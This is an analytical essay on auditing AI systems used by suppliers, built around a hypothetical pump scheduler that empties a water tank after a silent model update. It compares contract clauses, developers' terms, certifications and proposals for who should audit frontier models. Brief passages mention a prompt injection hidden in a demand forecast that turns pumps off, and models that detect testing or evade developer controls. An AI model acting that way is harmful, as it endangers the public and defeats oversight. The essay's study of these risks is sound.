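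The trigger for an extra audit is badly designed. It is a "Substantial Modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance with the clauses or alters its purpose, but the company may need an audit to find out whether a change affected compliance. An accident doesn't trigger an extra audit. If the company had used its yearly audit in February and a tank ran low in May, it could ask for information but might have to wait until January to inspect the supplier again. The company should add two triggers that are hard to dispute: a change of model version and a tank falling below a set level.

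The EU clauses also set no notice period and don't mention the buyer's regulator. Thirty days' notice is reasonable for a routine audit but much too long after an accident, when the company may need the logs within a day and interviews within a week. A supplier that misses the deadline for repairs is automatically in default. The main contract must still specify whether the company can then stop paying, return to its old controls, or leave with its data.

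The Commission publishes a light version of the clauses for AI that isn't high-risk, but only the high-risk version has detailed audit terms, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*. A supplier that describes its scheduler as a way to save electricity will probably suggest the light version, but the water company can still ask for the high-risk version.

### A tank runs low after a model update

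Suppose the water company signs the high-risk clauses with both extra triggers. The supplier's software requests the model by a general name, and the developer points that name to its newest version. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists one such name.

On 4 May the developer reassigns the name to a new version. Three nights later, a level sensor fails and sends blank readings. The old version kept the pumps running when this happened, but the new one treats a blank reading as a full tank and schedules no pumping. By five in the morning the tank is nearly empty, and a staff member switches the pumps to manual control.

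The tank level triggers an audit. The company's auditor interviews the supplier's engineers and finds that they haven't changed their code or their instructions to the model since January. The supplier's tests found no faults, but it ran them on the old version of the model, and none included a blank reading. The supplier logged the commands it sent to the pumps, but not the model's replies or which version produced them.

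The supplier asks the developer what changed. The developer sends its published documentation and offers a report on its security controls, neither of which mentions blank sensor readings. The water company has no contract with the developer, so it can't demand more. Its auditor can report that the software breached the 30% standard and that the model is the likely cause, but can't confirm the cause or say how often the breach will happen again.

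The developer may not have broken any promise. OpenAI tells customers to expect changes in behaviour between versions, according to a copy of its reference guide on Apidog, a site that hosts technical documentation. It classes these changes as "backwards-compatible", meaning that they shouldn't break a customer's software. A programmer would probably agree, since the new version accepts the same requests and returns schedules in the same format.

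The company could have spotted its weak position before signing, because the EU clauses require the supplier's technical documentation to describe any pre-trained model the supplier uses and the licence or contract that covers it.

### What developers' standard terms allow

OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) and Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) each give business customers a right to audit how the company handles data, but nothing else.

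| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer may audit | How OpenAI handles personal data, as far as data protection law requires | Anthropic's controls and its compliance with the data terms |
| How often | Once a year | Once in 12 months, or sooner if there are signs of a breach or a regulator requires it |
| Who pays | The customer | The customer, usually including Anthropic's own costs |
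| Limits on scope | The audit must be necessary to check data handling | Both sides must agree on the scope, dates and duration |
| Alternative | A summary of audit reports, where the law allows | Outside auditors' reports, on request |

Tank levels and demand forecasts usually aren't personal data, so the pump supplier may have no right to audit OpenAI. Anthropic's security promises cover everything a customer submits, so the audit right it gives customers is somewhat broader. Neither company's data terms let a customer investigate why a model turned off a pump.

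The supplier would also have trouble passing on what it learned. OpenAI treats audit results as its own confidential information. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow a customer to share confidential material only with employees, agents and advisers who need it. The pump supplier would probably need Anthropic's permission to show the water company a security report. The EU clauses, by contrast, let the buyer publish the conclusions of its audit.

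Anthropic provides its service "as is", without promising accurate output, and makes customers responsible for checking whether it suits their purpose. It limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses. Suppose the supplier pays €30,000 a year for the model, and the low tank costs the water company €400,000 in emergency deliveries and cleaning. Even if the supplier proved that Anthropic had broken the contract, it could recover at most €30,000, and probably much less.

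These terms are common in software sold to thousands of customers at a low price, and a developer can't know what every customer connects to its model. But they leave the supplier responsible to the water company for a part it can't inspect.

Anthropic's terms and a 2025 version of OpenAI's also prohibit customers from reverse engineering the service. Ordinary tests of a model's answers shouldn't count as reverse engineering, especially since Anthropic tells customers to evaluate those answers. It is less clear whether a supplier would be allowed to try to work out how the model processes blank readings internally.

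### What better terms would have changed

**Version pinning** means requesting a dated version of the model, so that an update can't reach the pumps until the supplier chooses to adopt it. OpenAI recommends pinning in the same reference guide. Pinning would have prevented the failure in May, but only while the developer kept the old version running. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, giving its minimum notice of 60 days. Requests to a retired model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

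Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* shows how this reaches a supplier's customers. Make, which sells software for automating office tasks, warned that any automation using two older Claude models would stop working that day. For the water company, an outright failure may be safer than a silent change, because software can detect an error and hand the pumps back to conventional controls, whereas a bad schedule is hard to distinguish from a good one.

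A cloud company can also replace a pinned version before its retirement date. Microsoft planned to retire some deployments of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026 but to start upgrading them automatically on 9 March, according to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. A pump supplier that expected to have until the end of the month could have lost three weeks of testing. The contract should require the supplier to turn off automatic upgrades if it can, and to tell the water company if it can't.

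**Change notices** give the company time to test a replacement. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. It may give less notice for safety or legal reasons. FSSCC's 18-month period is far longer than any of these.

Even after 18 months of daily schedules without a failure, the 3/*n* rule still puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 180. The company therefore also needs to replay old records and simulate rare faults.

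Notice gets shorter as it passes down the chain. If the supplier learns of a model's retirement 60 days ahead and takes a month to tell its customers, the water company has 30 days left. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells models from Anthropic and OpenAI, warns customers that it may adjust its notice periods to match the developer's schedule. The supplier can't promise more notice than it gets, but it can agree to forward every notice within two working days. Anthropic can also end a customer's whole agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, so the pumps need a fallback that doesn't depend on the model.

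With preserved logs, the auditor could have identified the model as the cause. The supplier should record the exact input, the model version, the full reply and the command that reached the pump. Under the EU clauses, the supplier must keep the logs it controls for the whole contract and hand them over at the end. An optional term also gives the buyer real-time access. The logs need little storage. If the software makes a new schedule every 15 minutes and each record takes up 20 kilobytes, a year of logs fills about 0.7 gigabytes.

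The clauses require logs to be detailed enough to identify dangerous situations, but they don't list the model version or the full reply as items to record. The water company should name both in its contract. It should also copy the logs to its own systems, in case the supplier goes bankrupt or becomes less cooperative during a dispute.

**A test copy** is a second installation of the scheduler that receives real or invented tank levels but can't control the pumps. The company could feed it a blank reading on 100 nights, first with the old version of the model and then with the new one. If the old version kept pumping every time and the new one stopped on 35 nights, the company would know what had changed and roughly how often it mattered, without needing the model's weights.

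However, nobody outside the developer can repeat the comparison once the old version is taken offline. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a retired model, but a small supplier might not be able to afford it. The water company should therefore run the comparison as soon as it receives notice of a change. Under the EU clauses, it can ask for tests in its own environment before delivery, and it should extend that right to every later version.

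A **flow-down clause** requires the supplier to obtain the same audit rights from its own suppliers. In principle, it would have let the auditor question the developer's engineers about the May update. FSSCC recommends such rights over the whole chain of critical subcontractors, whereas the EU clauses cover only the supplier.

Developers already accept flow-down terms for personal data. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to impose data protection duties similar to their own on the companies that process customers' data for them, largely because EU law requires it. No law makes them accept such terms for a pump supplier's audit rights. If the supplier signed a broad flow-down clause, it would probably be promising access it couldn't deliver. The water company could then claim damages or leave the contract, but it still couldn't inspect the model.

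A narrower clause is more likely to work. The supplier could promise to use only models that it can pin to a fixed version, to buy the longest notice period on offer, and to send the company's questions to the developer after an accident. It could also choose a model with downloadable weights and run it on its own servers. The developer could not then change the model without the supplier's help, and the auditor could examine the weights. But the supplier would have to run and secure the model itself, and the model might be less capable.

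### Relying on somebody else's audit

If the company can't inspect the developer itself, it can rely on work that others have done. The common substitutes examine quite different things:

| Substitute | What it examines | Does it cover model behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled audit | A provider's controls, chosen by a group of its customers | Only if the group puts it in the scope |
| SOC 2 report | A company's controls over security and related matters | No |
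| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI work | Not directly |
| AIUC-1 certificate | A particular AI agent and the controls around it | Yes, mainly under attack and in misuse |

#### Pooled audits

In a pooled audit, several customers agree on a scope and method and share the cost. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, a nonprofit association of European financial institutions, audits cloud providers this way. Its 2024 audit of Amazon Web Services ran from February to December, with all the fieldwork on site at two locations in Europe and North America. AWS's list of what the auditors examined includes access controls, responses to security incidents and how the company manages changes to its systems, but not the behaviour of AI models.

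The group's pooled method would also suit audits of an AI developer, since fifty customers could ask for tests that none of them could afford alone. But they would have to agree on what to test, and a bank worried about blocked payments would need different tests from a water company worried about blank sensors, even if both use the same model. FSSCC advises financial firms to keep the right to ask about their own risks after a pooled audit, and the water company should do the same.

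#### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

SOC 2 is an American reporting framework in which an outside accounting firm examines a company's controls. A Type II report covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. The pump supplier can learn from it whether the developer restricts access to customers' data, but not whether a new model handles blank readings correctly. The supplier might not see the full report. In its *Security Measures*, OpenAI offers "summary details" on reasonable request, while Anthropic offers the report itself.

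The AICPA, the accountants' body that governs SOC 2, has proposed new criteria for it and is taking comments until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy. KPMG expects the changes to cover emerging technologies such as AI. Better controls over how a developer releases updates would help the water company, but they wouldn't test its pump schedules.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might check that the pump supplier has a procedure for assessing new model versions. That check could have exposed the supplier's mistake, because a supplier that uses a general model name can't assess a version before it goes live. But the certificate doesn't show whether the supplier's tests included a failed sensor.

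#### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes closest to testing behaviour. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched this certification for AI agents in 2025. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026), it has more than 50 controls, and agents face thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests at least every quarter. Sensiba, an audit firm that offers the certification, says auditors must also review the agent's production code, configuration and logs.

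These tests might well have found the hidden instruction in a demand forecast that made the model switch off the pumps. They would be less likely to find the fault with blank readings, which involved no attacker and depended on how water tanks work. The certificate holders KPMG names include Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, and the coding tool Cursor, but none whose product controls industrial equipment. If the developer updated the model the day after a quarterly test, the new version could run the pumps for almost three months before the next test.

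The seller also has a lot of control over what the certificate covers. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. The seller also picks its auditor. AIUC writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Its founders argue that the insurance keeps AIUC honest, because it loses money if a certified agent causes damage. That argument is reasonable for damage the policy covers, so the water company should find out whether the policy covers an empty tank.

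Even Desai (2026), whose firm was the first auditor that AIUC accredited, warns in *Schellman CEO* that customers can mistake a narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. A water company that receives any of these documents should therefore check the model version, the date and the exclusions. A certificate for the supplier's customer-service chatbot, for example, does not cover the system that controls the pumps.

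### Who can get better terms

FSSCC found that customers' ability to negotiate with cloud providers often depends on their size, and that small and medium-sized financial firms may be at a disadvantage. These firms at least have regulators who expect audit clauses. A water company usually has no such regulator, and its supplier may be a small firm that accepted the developer's terms by clicking a button.

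A buyer with strong bargaining power can demand detailed information about a supplier's staff. When OpenAI buys services, its *Professional Services Security Measures* require subcontractors to name everyone who will work on a project at least 15 days before it starts, and to report any change of staff within 24 hours. A pump supplier has less bargaining power and would be unlikely to get OpenAI to name the engineers behind a model update.

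There is little public evidence on how often customers obtain or use audit rights. The best evidence comes from the pooled audits, which show that large financial firms do use these rights, mostly as a group. AWS says it had completed five annual audits with the European group by 2023. The group had 39 members in 2021, when Urbas (2021) described its audit of Google Cloud. London banks have had a similar group since 2019 (*The WCIT and Grant Thornton collaborate on first global audit*, Journal of Cyber Policy). These examples don't show how many customers asked for an audit and failed to get one, and providers have more reason to announce an audit than a refusal.

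Providers have a good argument against separate audits by each customer. Suppose a developer has 5,000 business customers, and each sends an auditor for three days a year. If two employees accompany each auditor, the visits take up 30,000 working days a year, or about 136 full-time jobs. Most of the auditors would ask the same questions about passwords and backups. Each visit could also leak secrets, including those of other customers. Cloud providers told FSSCC that managing different clauses for each financial firm was cumbersome, and asked for a flexible approach based on risk.

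This is a convincing reason to use one shared report for facts that are the same for everyone, such as who can enter a data centre, but a much weaker one for facts about one customer's use. No shared report will show how the model responds to a blank reading from a particular tank, but the supplier can let the water company test that without anyone visiting the developer.

The water company should therefore concentrate on terms that its supplier can deliver alone. Under the developer's standard terms, the supplier can request a dated version, keep complete logs, forward notices and provide a test copy. The water company also has far more influence over the supplier than over the developer. If 20 water companies use the same scheduler, they may provide most of the supplier's income. Split equally, a €60,000 audit would cost each of them €3,000, and they could agree on the scope fairly easily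 because they all need to know what happens when a sensor fails.

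## Who should hold which right: the competing proposals

Twenty water companies that share an audit of their pump software will still know little about the model behind it, because their supplier can't get them access to the developer. Somebody else has to inspect the developer, and proposals differ on who. The auditor must be able to get the access it needs without leaking secrets or causing an accident, and must have a reason to report bad news. Someone must also be able to act on what it finds.

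### Public bodies for the most sensitive tests

The case for public testing has two premises. Some tests, such as those that check whether a model can help with biological weapons, produce information that could do great harm if it leaked. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient when the developer chooses and pays them, as the Gujarat trial showed for pollution audits. If both premises are true, developers shouldn't decide who runs the tests where a leak or a lenient result would do the most damage.

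*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing nine auditing regimes in other industries. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

They rated each industry low, medium or high on several factors, including how uncertain its risks are, how badly it could hurt outsiders, how much a check costs and how sensitive the information is. Some measures were crude; for example, they judged public concern by the number of Google News results. They then looked at who designs each audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

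Public bodies did more of the work where the risks, costs and secrecy were greatest and a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, they take part in all three steps. In radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only supervises them.

Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies, or experts they appoint, carry out critical-risk tests that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors under public oversight could do most governance and security audits, along with simple black-box tests.

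The study shows who audits in each industry, but not how well they do it. Its ratings also leave a lot of room for disagreement about AI. On a scale from 1 to 3, nuclear cybersecurity averages 2.66 and accounting 1.43, while advanced AI could fall anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. Someone who thinks AI's risks are modest could accept the method and still conclude that private firms should do most audits.

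#### How many people it would take

Stein and colleagues estimated staffing by scaling other industries' public audit teams to the size of the American generative AI industry, which was then about $25 billion a year.

| Audits | Public staff in the US | Staff if scaled to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
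| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities, radio devices or accounting | 30 or fewer | Fewer than 30 |

They conclude that a large jurisdiction such as the US or EU could need hundreds of staff, but acknowledge that the individual figures are shaky. The highest estimate multiplies a team of 40 by at least 31, and the number of audits depends more on how many frontier models there are than on how much revenue those models generate.

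A better check uses their assumption that investigating a single threat may take up to a dozen auditors. A regulator testing five developers at once for four threats each would then need up to 240 people, which is also in the hundreds.

Public bodies are well placed to get access, since the law can compel it and their staff can get security clearances. They can still cause accidents, as the UK institute did when it left internet access on during a hacking test. They don't depend on developers' fees, but a government that wants its country to win an AI race may not welcome a damaging report. Their power to act varies widely. The European Commission can take a model off the market, whereas the UK institute tests models only with their developers' consent.

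### Licensed firms for most of the work

Fathom and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would give licensed private firms a much larger role. They argue that governments can't quickly hire enough specialists, that competing firms will develop better tests, and that a regulator can revoke a bad firm's licence.

Public and private auditing can also follow one another. In several industries that Stein and colleagues studied, public bodies used what they learned from continued access to write standard guidelines, and private auditors gradually took over some of the work. interface, a European think tank, wants governments to fund a market of private assessors while they build their own testing capacity. For instance, the AI Office could develop a reliable test for hacking ability and then license firms to run it.

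The AI assurance market isn't ready for most of the work yet. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes it as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Licensing could exclude firms with poor security or too little skill, but it wouldn't give the remaining firms a reason to report bad news as long as developers choose and pay them. A private auditor also can't stop a release, so its findings matter only if they reach an official who can.

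### A separate right for civil society and academics

A developer tests for the harms it worries about, and a regulator mostly tests for the harms its law covers. Neither is likely to check whether the pump software leaves poorer districts short of water in a drought. Supporters of a separate right for outsiders argue that somebody has to be free to investigate questions like this without being invited.

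The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance* (2023) counts civil society, academia and commercial services among the assessors that AI will need. Hartmann and colleagues go further and want a legal right of access, which the AI Act doesn't give researchers.

These outsiders have the strongest reason to report bad news, because publishing findings is their job. That incentive may even be too strong, since a dramatic flaw is easier to publish than a clean result. Their freedom to report also depends on where their income comes from. In a discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research writes that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Losing those relationships would threaten the survival of an organisation that depends on testing contracts.

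Giving independent researchers safe access is hard because few universities could protect a frontier model's weights from a determined thief. Researchers who need the weights would have to work on the developer's computers or a regulator's. They also can't order anyone to fix a fault. Publicity sometimes gets faults fixed, but researchers' findings would be more useful if regulators had to answer serious reports by a set deadline.

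### Developers choosing their own assessors

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", as a complement to internal safety work. It argues that developers know their systems best, that few outsiders can do rigorous and secure work, and that different assessors' results are hard to compare without technical standards. It concludes that developers should decide when outside help would tell them something useful.

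The Forum says outside assessors can confirm the developer's own results, test the model with different methods, or add expertise that the developer lacks. Repeating a developer's tests can expose scoring errors and show that a result depends on the exact wording of a prompt. The Forum also thinks outside assessors are particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the necessary data. Stein and colleagues take a similar view on this point.

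The Forum suggests that a limited check of the developer's work may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold. This advice is circular because the developer's own tests usually determine how far away the model is. If those tests miss a dangerous ability, the model will seem to need less outside scrutiny than it does.

When developers invite evaluators, they can provide deep access safely because everything stays on their own computers, and they can fix a fault the same day. But invited evaluators have less incentive to report problems, because a developer that dislikes a report can invite someone else next time. They can still be honest; METR, for example, has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic.

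OpenAI's recent programme shows how much discretion this leaves. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of partners and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it. Because the programme is voluntary, nobody can make OpenAI provide the rest of the access it promised.

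### What developers said about compulsory audits in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had gone well beyond the Forum's position. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supported the Illinois law and asked Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026), on 9 September it called for mandatory national rules, including common protocols for independent assessment and required alignment tests before release. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) presents this as a reversal, although OpenAI had already taken most of this position in its June agenda.

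Six days later, OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company has supported a federal mandate for third-party assessments.

Anthropic circulated its own draft federal bill, which leaked in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

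The dispute was mainly about what would happen after an evaluation. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Chemical weapons are not on that list, so the government might have no power under the bill to block a model even if an evaluator found that it gives expert help with nerve gas.

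Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic has said it will revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

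Both companies' proposals would also override some state laws, so a developer that supports a federal audit may face fewer or weaker audits than the states would have required. One possible example is a Massachusetts Senate proposal for independent evaluations every four months, three times as often as in Illinois. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that developers disagree about the Massachusetts proposal.

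### The case for waiting

Some people doubt that anyone should have to commission an audit yet. They argue that evaluations don't reliably measure what matters, that a law would make today's weak methods routine, and that the public would then trust models that had passed these evaluations.

The first premise has good support. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Cotra has similar doubts. But neither concludes that outside scrutiny should wait. Cotra wants developers to publish more evidence, and the Center thinks outside assessments could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more perspectives.

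Stein and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. They want public bodies to do more audits while the risks are poorly understood, because that is how the bodies will learn to do them. This seems right for access to a developer's records and models, but not for certifying that a model is safe. A law can require access without requiring certification, and false comfort comes mostly from certification. If governments wait to require access, developers decide in the meantime who may inspect their systems.

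### One deep audit or several overlapping ones

Suppose one deep audit has an 80% chance of finding a certain flaw, and three shallower audits each have a 50% chance. If the shallower audits miss things independently, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, which is higher than the deep audit's. But if the flaw is visible only in the model's activations and none of the three auditors can see those, all three will miss it. More black-box audits also won't help much against a model that can detect when it is being tested.

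*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, which call for several assessors to divide the work according to their expertise. This brings in more skills, but if one team checks the biological safeguards and another checks how the company monitors its agents, only one team checks each part. Overlap would mean giving two teams the same part and letting them choose different methods. This is expensive, so it makes most sense for the few judgements on which a release depends.

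### Open access or vetting for researchers

Supporters of open access and supporters of vetting often have different kinds of access in mind. Judging researchers by their conduct is enough for tests run from an ordinary account, but access to a model's activations or to versions without safeguards requires vetting. Deciding how strict that vetting should be is harder.

Stein and colleagues want security clearances for grey-box and white-box audits of highly capable models. Clearances are reasonable for tests involving weapons, but they would probably shut out most foreign researchers, including Europeans who study American models that Europeans use. A researcher studying activations for signs of racial bias poses much less danger than one studying nerve gas. Vetting should therefore depend on the material as well as the depth of access, and the developer shouldn't do it.

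### Whether operators should audit developers directly

Of all the holders, only the water company can act immediately, by switching the pumps to manual control. It also has a strong reason to find faults that affect its service, though less reason to publish them. But a developer can't safely open its model to thousands of customers, and few water companies could interpret what they saw.

Documents alone aren't enough. RockCyber, a consultancy, complains that most buyers collect suppliers' attestations and treat the amount of paper as a sign of rigour. A shared public finding would be better, provided it named the model version, the date, the conditions the auditor tested and the failures the auditor found. One competent team could then test the system for every customer.

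The compulsory audits now available wouldn't produce that finding. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act are about catastrophes, and the European Commission doesn't have to publish its evaluations. A water regulator could fill the gap by collecting operators' questions and having a public body or a licensed firm test the models many of them use. It would need to check only once how each model handles a blank sensor reading. Each company would still have to test its own scheduler, because the supplier's code could turn a sensible reply from the model into a dangerous command.
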